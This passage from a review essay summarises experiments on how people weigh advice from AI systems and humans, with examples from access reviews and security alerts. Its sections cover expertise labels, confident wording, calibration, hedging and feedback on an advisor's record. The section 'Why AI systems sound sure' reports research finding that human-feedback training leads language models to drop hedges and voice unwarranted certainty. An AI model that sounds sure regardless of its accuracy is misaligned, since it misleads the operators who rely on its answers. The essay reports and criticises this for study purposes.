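However, these algorithms were not chatbots. When Logg and colleagues asked people to define "algorithm", the most common kind of answer described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People who trust a formula to average estimates may not trust software that writes paragraphs as much.

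*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

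The experiment by Maier and colleagues is another reason not to use trust ratings to predict behavior. It is a weaker test of how much people weight each kind of advice, because the chatbot and the human advisors suggested nearly the same donation when they suggested one (£36.7 and £35.9 on average). There is also no correct amount to donate.

Two other experiments found that people combine a modern AI's advice with their own judgment. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants changed their pension investments in the direction an AI system recommended, but kept considerable weight on their first choices and often made changes the system had not suggested. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about city services. When they saw recommendations from two AI sources, they kept about a third of the weight on their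 own first forecast. They would have done the same if they had treated all three opinions equally, so there is little sign that they discounted the AI advice.

However, AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that found people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. The preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. That could help explain why Logg and colleagues got different results, since their participants were guessing at song charts and strangers' weights. Deciding whether a colleague keeps a database role probably feels more like those tasks than like choosing one's own medical treatment, so I would not expect operators to be strongly averse to AI advice. That is a guess, because operators may be blamed for a breach,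 which would give them a personal stake in the decision.

Some advice comes from an algorithm and a person working together (a human-in-the-loop system), such as an AI recommendation that a security vendor's staff have checked. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compared such advice with advice from algorithms alone and from human experts. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Stating each source's accuracy increased the use of all three, and participants relied more on the more accurate sources, whatever their type. Telling operators that a person checked the advice may therefore affect them less than giving them a believable accuracy figure.

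### Labels of expertise

In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, information about the advisor's quality was the strongest predictor of how much weight people gave advice. People moved 32% of the way toward advice from advisors described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. Some experimenters called the advisor a novice or an expert, while others said the advice averaged many people's estimates. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, also found that people discounted an expert's advice less than a novice's.

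If the descriptions are true, a range of 32% to 48% is probably too narrow, because the best weight under Bednarik and Schultze's formula varies much more with the advisor's accuracy. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compared how 46 people used advice with a similar mathematical ideal. The participants adjusted the weight they gave advice to the advisor's competence, but they gave even an advisor more accurate than themselves a weight below 0.5.

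False or empty descriptions have the opposite problem of giving advice more influence than it deserves. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, labelling advice with the word "algorithm" raised the weight people gave it by 12 to 16 percentage points. The numbers were identical under either label, so the increase could not have reflected any difference in accuracy. An AI product with "security expert" in its name might gain influence in the same way, although none of these experiments tested product names.

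Bailey and colleagues found that people gave more weight to more accurate advice when they examined accuracy alone. But they could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their effect sizes and left it out of their main model. Their data therefore don't show whether people recognize good advice or only respond to good descriptions of it, or how closely people follow accuracy when a label points the other way.

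Accuracy measured on similar decisions is better evidence of expertise than a title. An AI system that is right about 95% of group memberships may do much worse on sign-in policies, and a single overall percentage would not show the difference.

### The operator's own expertise

Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving other people's advice* that people who know more about a subject give less weight to advice. This is often reasonable, since an administrator who is much more accurate than the AI should give its recommendation little weight. Experts go wrong when they discount advice that is at least as good as their own judgment.

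The national security professionals in the sixth experiment by Logg and colleagues seem to have done this. The experiment compared 70 of them, mostly US government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, even on the photograph, where they had no special knowledge.

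The public and the professionals made about equally accurate forecasts with human advice, but the public did better with algorithmic advice because the professionals used it so little. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differed in many ways besides expertise. In their reanalysis, Himmelstein and Budescu found that professionals, like the public, were more likely to adopt advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

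Most of the advice in that experiment was good, so the professionals' resistance was bound to reduce their accuracy. The exception was the advice about cyberattack sanctions, which was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance to an event that did happen, so ignoring it would have helped. But Logg and colleagues reported accuracy only for the three forecasts combined, so their results do not show whether resisting the advice made the professionals more accurate on that question. In signal detection terms, the professionals had a bias toward rejecting advice, but it is unknown whether they were also better at discriminating between right and wrong advice.

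Professionals do not always resist algorithms. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe an experiment in which family doctors estimated the probability of cancer in hypothetical patients and then received advice from a validated risk algorithm. The doctors gave it an average weight of 0.54. They may have known that such tools had been tested in medicine, while the security professionals received no information about their algorithm's accuracy. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026) studied sonar analysts deciding whether images showed mines. In *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, they describe the effects found in this kind of research on specialists as often mixed and hard to generalize.

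An operator's expertise therefore may not protect against bad advice. Experts who simply reject more advice, both good and bad, are stricter but no better at judging it, like the operators who saw the warning in Design B. Knowledge helps operators tell good advice from bad only if they use it to check the particular recommendation, for example by remembering that an account belongs to a service that runs once a year.

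### Why people sometimes adopt an AI's answer whole

Operators sometimes follow an AI's answer completely, even if people usually move less than halfway toward advice. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no decision leaves no room for compromise. Suppose an analyst thinks a flagged sign-in is 45% likely to be harmless, and an AI system puts the probability at 95%. If the analyst gives the advice a weight of 0.4, their estimate rises to 65% and they close the alert. A second analyst who starts at 10% and gives the advice the same weight rises only to 44% and keeps the alert open. In the record, the first appears to have followed the advice completely and the second to have ignored it.

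This can't be the whole explanation. In the yes-or-no judgments that Berger and colleagues collected, people who disagreed with an AI usually kept their own answer instead of switching to the AI's.

The difficulty of the question may also affect how much weight people give advice. Wang and Du found that participants discounted advice less on hard tasks, where they were less confident in their first answer. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people with no particular information about the advisor moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as predicting share prices, and 35% on questions with a definite answer. But contestants on the Norwegian game show gave advice no more weight on questions where their own estimates were worse. In the first photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who found the task harder did not rely on the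 advice more. These results would be consistent if people take advice when they feel unsure, because feeling unsure is only loosely related to being wrong. An operator who misjudges an access request with complete confidence would then be no more open to correction than one who has judged it well.

The remaining candidate is the lack of a first judgment. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2012) by asking students to estimate the calories in foods. In their first study, one group saw the name of each food, made an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. A second group saw six estimates but only a letter in place of the food's name, so they had no basis for an opinion of their own.

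The students who didn't know which food they were assessing were less confident but made better final estimates. Their average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who knew. The students who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5% of the time, while the others gave the pieces of advice more equal weight.

The second study gave students advice without first asking for their own estimate. Those who saw the food's name still had an average error of 76 calories, against 66 for those who saw only a letter. Apparently the students who saw the name formed an opinion anyway and favored the advice that agreed with it. Whether people know enough to have an opinion therefore probably matters more than whether anyone asks them to record it. An administrator who knows a team well may discount a recommendation about its members without writing down a first answer. Someone who asks an AI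 how to fix an unfamiliar system is closer to the students who saw only a letter.

Those students had six independent estimates to compare, and the estimates were fairly good on average. An operator who has no opinion and sees one AI answer has nothing to average it with, so the obvious choice is to adopt it whole. Having no opinion helped the students by keeping them from favoring their own mistakes, but it would leave an operator with no reason to doubt a single wrong answer.

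## Confident wording and fluent explanations

Someone who can't judge an answer by its content can still notice how sure it sounds. People tend to assume that a more confident advisor is better informed, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is reasonable when more confident answers are more often right. A colleague who says "that account is definitely unused" has probably checked, while one who says "I think it's unused" may not have. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) cites research in which people's confidence and accuracy often rise together, and other studies in which the link is weak or absent. The heuristic misleads people when an advisor sounds equally sure about right and wrong answers.

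### Overconfident advisors

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisors' estimates of how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor's probabilities were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. In two of them, an advisor's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisor was.

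Overconfidence can make people less credible once others discover it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to evaluate witnesses. In a version described in the magazine *The Psychologist*, participants at first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, concluded from further experiments that credibility depends on whether a witness's confidence is justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

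Sah and colleagues suspected that these results differed from Price and Stone's because the witnesses' errors were easier to notice. To test this, they asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen a better picture. They varied the advisor's confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisors were 95% sure on average and unsure ones 30%. Accurate advisors were right about all of the first five photographs, and inaccurate ones were wrong about all five.

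In their first study, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each of these photographs. They rated the confident advisor who kept being wrong least credible, at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the unsure advisor who was equally wrong. Accurate advisors influenced participants much more than inaccurate ones, with a weight of advice of 0.84 against 0.54. Advisors' confidence had no detectable effect on the weight of advice.

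A second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the advisor was. Some participants received this feedback free, some received none, and others could buy it with the lottery tickets they were earning, at one ticket per photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight of advice, confident advisor | Weight of advice, unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
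| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically reliable. Participants without feedback followed confident advisors almost completely, and gave inaccurate advisors as much weight as accurate ones (0.79 and 0.77). When feedback was for sale, 35% of those with a confident advisor bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure advisor, so people were less likely to check the advisors who influenced them more.

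*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people needed to learn the correct answers to adjust to how reliable a language model's advice was. Operators who make access decisions usually get little feedback unless they search logs or ask a manager, so confident wording from an AI system could keep influencing them for a long time.

People may keep trusting someone they know was overconfident if that person showed the confidence nonverbally. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared verbal and nonverbal expressions of confidence. Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2018) quotes Meikle as saying that overconfident candidates who had shown their confidence nonverbally "remained the most trusted and desirable choice" after participants learned the truth. One possible reason is that posture and tone contain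 no specific claim that anyone can prove false. These experiments were about people, but an AI system that never says "I'm certain" and always answers smoothly and at once might keep people's trust after mistakes in a similar way.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who think more reflectively rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. Forecasters could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more between predictions. An AI that marks some recommendations as uncertain may therefore lose less credibility than its makers fear.

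### Calibration and the checking of answers

An AI system's stated confidence can be informative in two ways. The first is calibration, or how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. About 90% of the answers a well-calibrated system gives with 90% confidence are right. The second is separation, or how much higher the system's confidence is for right answers than for wrong ones.

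An AI can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If an AI is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator choose which answers to check. Another AI might attach "99% sure" to every right answer and "98% sure" to every wrong one. It would be badly calibrated, but an operator who noticed the pattern could find every mistake.

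Separation is especially useful when operators have time to check only some recommendations. In an invented example, an AI system makes 400 recommendations about who should keep access, and 80% of them are right. The system marks 300 of the 400 "sure" and the other 100 "unsure".

| Label | Recommendations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 300 | 270 (90%) | 30 |
| Unsure | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 |
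| Total | 400 | 320 (80%) | 80 |

An operator who checks only the 100 "unsure" recommendations will find 50 of the 80 errors, or 62.5%, assuming that every check reveals the truth. If the AI is equally accurate but all 400 recommendations sound sure, an operator with no other clue can only choose 100 to check at random. That would find about 20 errors, or 25%.

The labels help only because recommendations labeled "unsure" are wrong more often than those labeled "sure". If the AI labeled a random quarter of its recommendations "unsure", checking those would again find about 25% of the errors. Even with good labels, 30 errors remain among the "sure" recommendations, which operators may check less carefully because of the label.

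### What language models know and what users think they know

A language model's internal probabilities can often help predict its errors, but users don't see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with participants' estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false. Participants saw only the answer and a written explanation.

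Steyvers and colleagues measured separation as how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The labels in the checking example would score about 0.73 if ties count as half. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 for GPT-4o on trivia. Participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

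The explanations therefore left out most of what the models' internal confidence could have revealed. The models were older, and the researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of confidence, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. The exact scores may not apply to an AI that makes few mistakes. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at estimating the model's accuracy on it.

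In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. They combined each confidence level with three lengths: a bare statement, typically nine words long, a short explanation, and a long explanation of about 64 to 115 words. Because they spread the nine versions evenly across the questions, they could separate the effect of confident wording from that of length.

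Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. In signal detection terms, longer explanations made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Separation was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then simulated wording that matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the participants' estimates for which the two already matched. These estimates were better calibrated than the full set and separated right answers from wrong ones more successfully. Because the simulation reused existing responses, nobody used a system that consistently hedged when its internal confidence was low. People who did might learn to use the hedges or start to ignore them.

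Knowing which answers were doubtful did not lead participants to choose better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They had little knowledge of their own to rely on. An operator who learns that a recommendation is doubtful can check the sign-in log or ask the account's owner, so this knowledge should be more useful in access work than it was in this experiment.

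### Hedges and plain statements

A hedge is a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" that weakens a claim. In an early experiment on hedging by AI, reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities. Participants saw only the first words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They never saw the answers, so their decisions could not have been based on an explanation or on knowing whether an answer was right.

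Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or began with a plain statement such as "The answer is...", and about 10% of the time when it hedged. An AI system therefore doesn't have to claim certainty to sound sure. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions without asking about confidence, only 5% of the replies expressed any certainty or doubt. Users would probably have taken nearly all the rest as confident.

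Telling those models to express their confidence only partly solved the problem. They were right more often when they sounded certain (53%) than when they hedged (32%), but almost half of their confident answers were still wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also tested people who learned the correct answer after each of 50 questions. When the AI sounded certain only if it was right and hedged only if it was wrong, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. This group chose correctly only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when the AI's wording again matched its accuracy. A group that instead saw five hedged answers that were right recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that a few confident errors can make later hedges less useful.

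The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar task that bilingual participants did in English and in French, German or Japanese. They relied on certain-sounding openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese. If an international company translates its AI's warnings word for word, staff may therefore be less cautious in some offices than in others.

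To estimate the resulting risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of certain-sounding answers that were wrong by the share that people relied on. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's certain-sounding answers to exam questions were wrong, so people would be expected to follow a wrong answer about 7% of the time when the model sounded certain. The expected rate in Japanese was about 12%. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is plausible only when they can't judge the content. It also combines error rates on exam questions with reliance rates on trivia answers, so it is a rough guide at best.

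### Length, citations and fluency

Confident wording, length and fluency (how smoothly a text reads) often occur together in an AI's answers, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The experiments with only the first words of a reply show that confident wording can affect people without a long or fluent explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found that length has an effect even when stated confidence is the same.

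However, a long explanation usually contains more reasons and technical terms than a short one, and any of these might persuade people. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to make a text easier or harder to read while keeping its content, length and stated confidence the same. None of these experiments did that, so they do not show how much fluency contributes by itself.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when they barely supported the answer. A link to a company's access policy would help an operator who opens it and compares the policy with the recommendation. If the operator only notices the link, it may increase trust in the same way as a longer explanation.

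Reviewers using a tool like Microsoft's Access Review Agent could be more willing to accept a recommendation when its justification is longer, even if the score behind it is the same. A company could test this by showing different reviewers short and long justifications for the same recommendations, some of them wrong.

### Why AI systems sound sure

One reason language models use confident wording is the way companies train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on human ratings, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

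Zhou and colleagues found that models from before this training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while models from after it did the opposite. They also tested an open-source reward model on short replies about capital cities. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, certain-sounding ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The human ratings behind that reward model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so raters apparently disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. Training on these ratings would make a model more likely to produce plain statements, which people trust about as much as certain-sounding ones.

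Training on human approval could therefore make wrong answers more convincing by removing the hedges that would have warned people. This is an inference from two separate findings, one about ratings and one about reliance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that raters' preference for detailed answers could add to the problem. They also suggest that, regardless of ratings, once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it, whether or not the answer is right.

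More recent research suggests that models released after 2023 still have this problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that models tend to favor decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, so they use few hedges. It also cites earlier work in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. The confidence an AI states when asked may therefore be no better than its usual wording for identifying errors.

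### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Advice can also change how confident people are in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether people's self-confidence moves toward the confidence an AI expresses, which is called confidence alignment. If it does, an analyst who feels uneasy about closing an alert might lose that unease after a confident recommendation, and so lose a useful reason to investigate.

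*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports results consistent with this. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right made a smaller difference (about 0.14 points), and the type of explanation had no detectable effect. The effect of certainty was small because participants were quite confident in every condition.

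People may become much more confident when they know almost nothing about a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about minor visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

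In one experiment with 812 people and no money at stake, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" responses from 17% to 1%. The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones raised accuracy with the AI to 17%, but average confidence was still 73.5. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

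Marcoccia and colleagues compared having AI advice with having none and did not vary how sure the advice sounded, so the mere presence of an answer may explain their results, and confident wording may have added nothing. The questions were also unusual in that the AI got nearly all of them wrong, and most companies would soon stop using such an AI. Still, the finding suggests that people reviewing access in Entra may choose "Don't know" less often when a recommendation is on the screen.

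People's confidence also affects whether they ask for advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a staff retreat, with the option of seeing an AI-written plan. Participants asked for the plan 81% of the time, and were more likely to ask if they had little confidence in themselves or a lot of confidence in AI. Those who asked became more confident in the AI, but they may differ from those who didn't ask.

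The researchers therefore ran a second study in which they randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or none. Receiving advice again increased confidence in the AI. The evidence is weak for Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that it also increased people's confidence in themselves. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups once the researchers accounted for people's initial self-confidence. They based their conclusion on a barely significant finding (p = 0.042) that later self-confidence depended somewhat less on earlier self-confidence among people who received advice. That could mean that less confident people gained some confidence while more confident people lost some. Advice also did not affect how confident people felt before planning a later event without it.

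Colombatto and colleagues had also removed three important steps from each AI plan. Participants who saw the AI's plan wrote more complete plans, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for participants who planned alone. But they included only 18% of the removed steps, while those who planned alone included 25%. An administrator who starts from an AI's draft of a sign-in policy could also write a fuller policy but forget the emergency account that the draft left out.

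## What people learn from an advisor's record

An operator who uses the same AI system for months can judge it by its record as well as by how it sounds. The most direct way to judge the record is outcome feedback, which means learning after a decision whether it was correct. Operators often don't get this feedback, so they need some other sign of whether the advice is good.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

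One available sign is how often the advisor agrees with you. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions that a judge and an advisor answer independently:

agreement rate = (a × b) + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the share of questions the judge gets right and b is the share the advisor gets right. The first part covers agreement on right answers and the second covers agreement on wrong ones. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. The judge can therefore tell which advisor is better, although the 20-point gap in accuracy shrinks to an 8-point gap in agreement. A judge who guesses learns nothing, because they agree with every advisor half the time.

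People can judge advisors better by giving more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure about. Suppose the same judge is right 95% of the time when sure. On those questions, the judge will agree with the better advisor 77% of the time and the worse one 59% of the time, so most of the gap between the advisors reappears. An administrator who knows that a payroll clerk left in May can trust an AI system less if it recommends keeping the clerk's access, without waiting for anyone to confirm the mistake.

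Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people do this with 46 volunteers, who briefly saw two boxes of dots and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Four recorded advisors, two of them 80% accurate and two 60% accurate, then gave their opinions. One advisor in each pair said "I'm sure" only when right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual questions. In both groups, the more accurate advisors changed people's answers more, and so did those whose confidence was informative. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, although with 23 people in each they could have missed a moderate one.

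### Shared mistakes

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy if the judge and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes. In a second experiment, again with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung programmed advisors to agree more or less often when the participant was wrong. Participants got about seven in ten questions right. One advisor agreed with an average of 5.5 of the seven right answers and 2.5 of the three wrong ones, so it agreed 80% of the time but was right 60% of the time. Another agreed with 5.5 of the right answers and 0.5 of the wrong ones, so it agreed 60% of the time and was right 80% of the time.

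Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them, and the advisors' accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how much the advice changed participants' confidence, so they may have noticed more than they reported. Participants with feedback trusted the accurate advisors more, but they also gave extra trust to advisors who agreed with them, even though the feedback showed that these advisors were no more accurate than the others.

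The third experiment used advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often, but on different occasions. Without feedback, people most trusted an advisor who tended to agree when they were already sure. With feedback, they trusted that advisor least and preferred one who tended to support their right answers when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful. Some of these differences were too small to be reliable.

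People seem to judge software in a similar way. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people didn't know how well a model performed, their reliance on it depended partly on how often it agreed with answers they were confident in. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall performance. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people rated decision aids that made human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than aids with the opposite pattern of errors.

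Operators and AI systems often work from the same records, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If both treat a recent sign-in as proof that someone needs access, both will wrongly conclude that a former contractor still needs an account that only a forgotten script uses. The operator would then trust the AI more because it made the same mistake. The AI may also influence how confident people are. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's self-confidence moved toward the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it when they later worked alone. Real-time feedback weakened the effect.

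### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from the record of a language model they talk to. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half right.

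Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the switch rate in the fifth conversation for all four experiments, with a dash where the researchers did not test a condition.

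| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
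| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question each student felt unsure about. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the unhelpful assistant less than the helpful one, but 61% still switched to the unhelpful assistant's answer after seeing it make four errors in a row. Students without feedback followed all three assistants about equally.

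The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The final question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). On this question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was over-acceptance. With feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of students, and the unhelpful one, which had been wrong every time before, persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

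Some students in this experiment saw only a static one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Hints persuaded 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for conversations. A good record also made hints more persuasive, as long as students got feedback. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that talking to the assistant made its record matter more, so students may simply have learned how reliable its answers were.

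The results without feedback depend partly on the design. In the first four conversations, participants had answered half the questions correctly, and the assistant agreed with them on half. Agreement with their confident answers therefore could not help them judge its accuracy, although it had helped the people judging dots. Operators who know their systems well may be better able to judge an assistant this way. But even across all 30 questions, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

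The first three experiments also used psychology students at one American university, who were not paid for right answers and had only five short conversations. They may have cared less about being right than an operator would.

### Trusting the advisor and judging the answer

People learned from feedback how far to trust the assistant in general, but apparently not which answers to accept. In the last conversation of the first experiment, students switched 76% of the time when the assistant was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, feedback changed their response bias, but their discrimination stayed close to zero.

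A good record can therefore make a rare mistake more dangerous. In the third experiment, the helpful assistant persuaded more students to give up a correct answer when they had feedback (67%) than when they had none (38%). Operators whose AI system is nearly always right could be in the same position as students who had watched the assistant succeed four times.

The fourth experiment compared an AI advisor with human ones, using 263 decision-makers recruited online, all of whom received feedback. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% to a human's. A helpful record did not reliably raise the AI's influence above its starting level, while a mixed record reduced it, so people's trust seems to have started high and fallen with errors. The human advisors were other participants who had to argue for assigned answers and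 often knew little about the subject, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to a knowledgeable colleague.

Arguing for the truth gave advisors only a limited advantage. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an advisor's record could not explain the result. They estimated that being right made the AI about 17 percentage points more persuasive with participants who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive with those who were 50% confident. Hints showed no such advantage. In the fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded 65% of people when right and 33% when wrong. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference of borderline significance. People who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade.

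People also did not become warier of an assistant after noticing that it had made a false claim. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who received no feedback switched to the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But in the fifth conversation, they followed the unhelpful assistant at least as readily as the helpful one. An operator who rejects a bad recommendation may be no more careful with the next one unless somebody confirms that the first was wrong.

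### Whether people and AI do better together

If people can't tell which advice to accept, giving them the final decision may waste some of a good AI's accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

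People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger for tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27), which most access decisions resemble. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people with AI did somewhat better than either alone (0.19), though this could be due to chance.

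Results also depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with the same accuracy on three tasks. The table gives the results for two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
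|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

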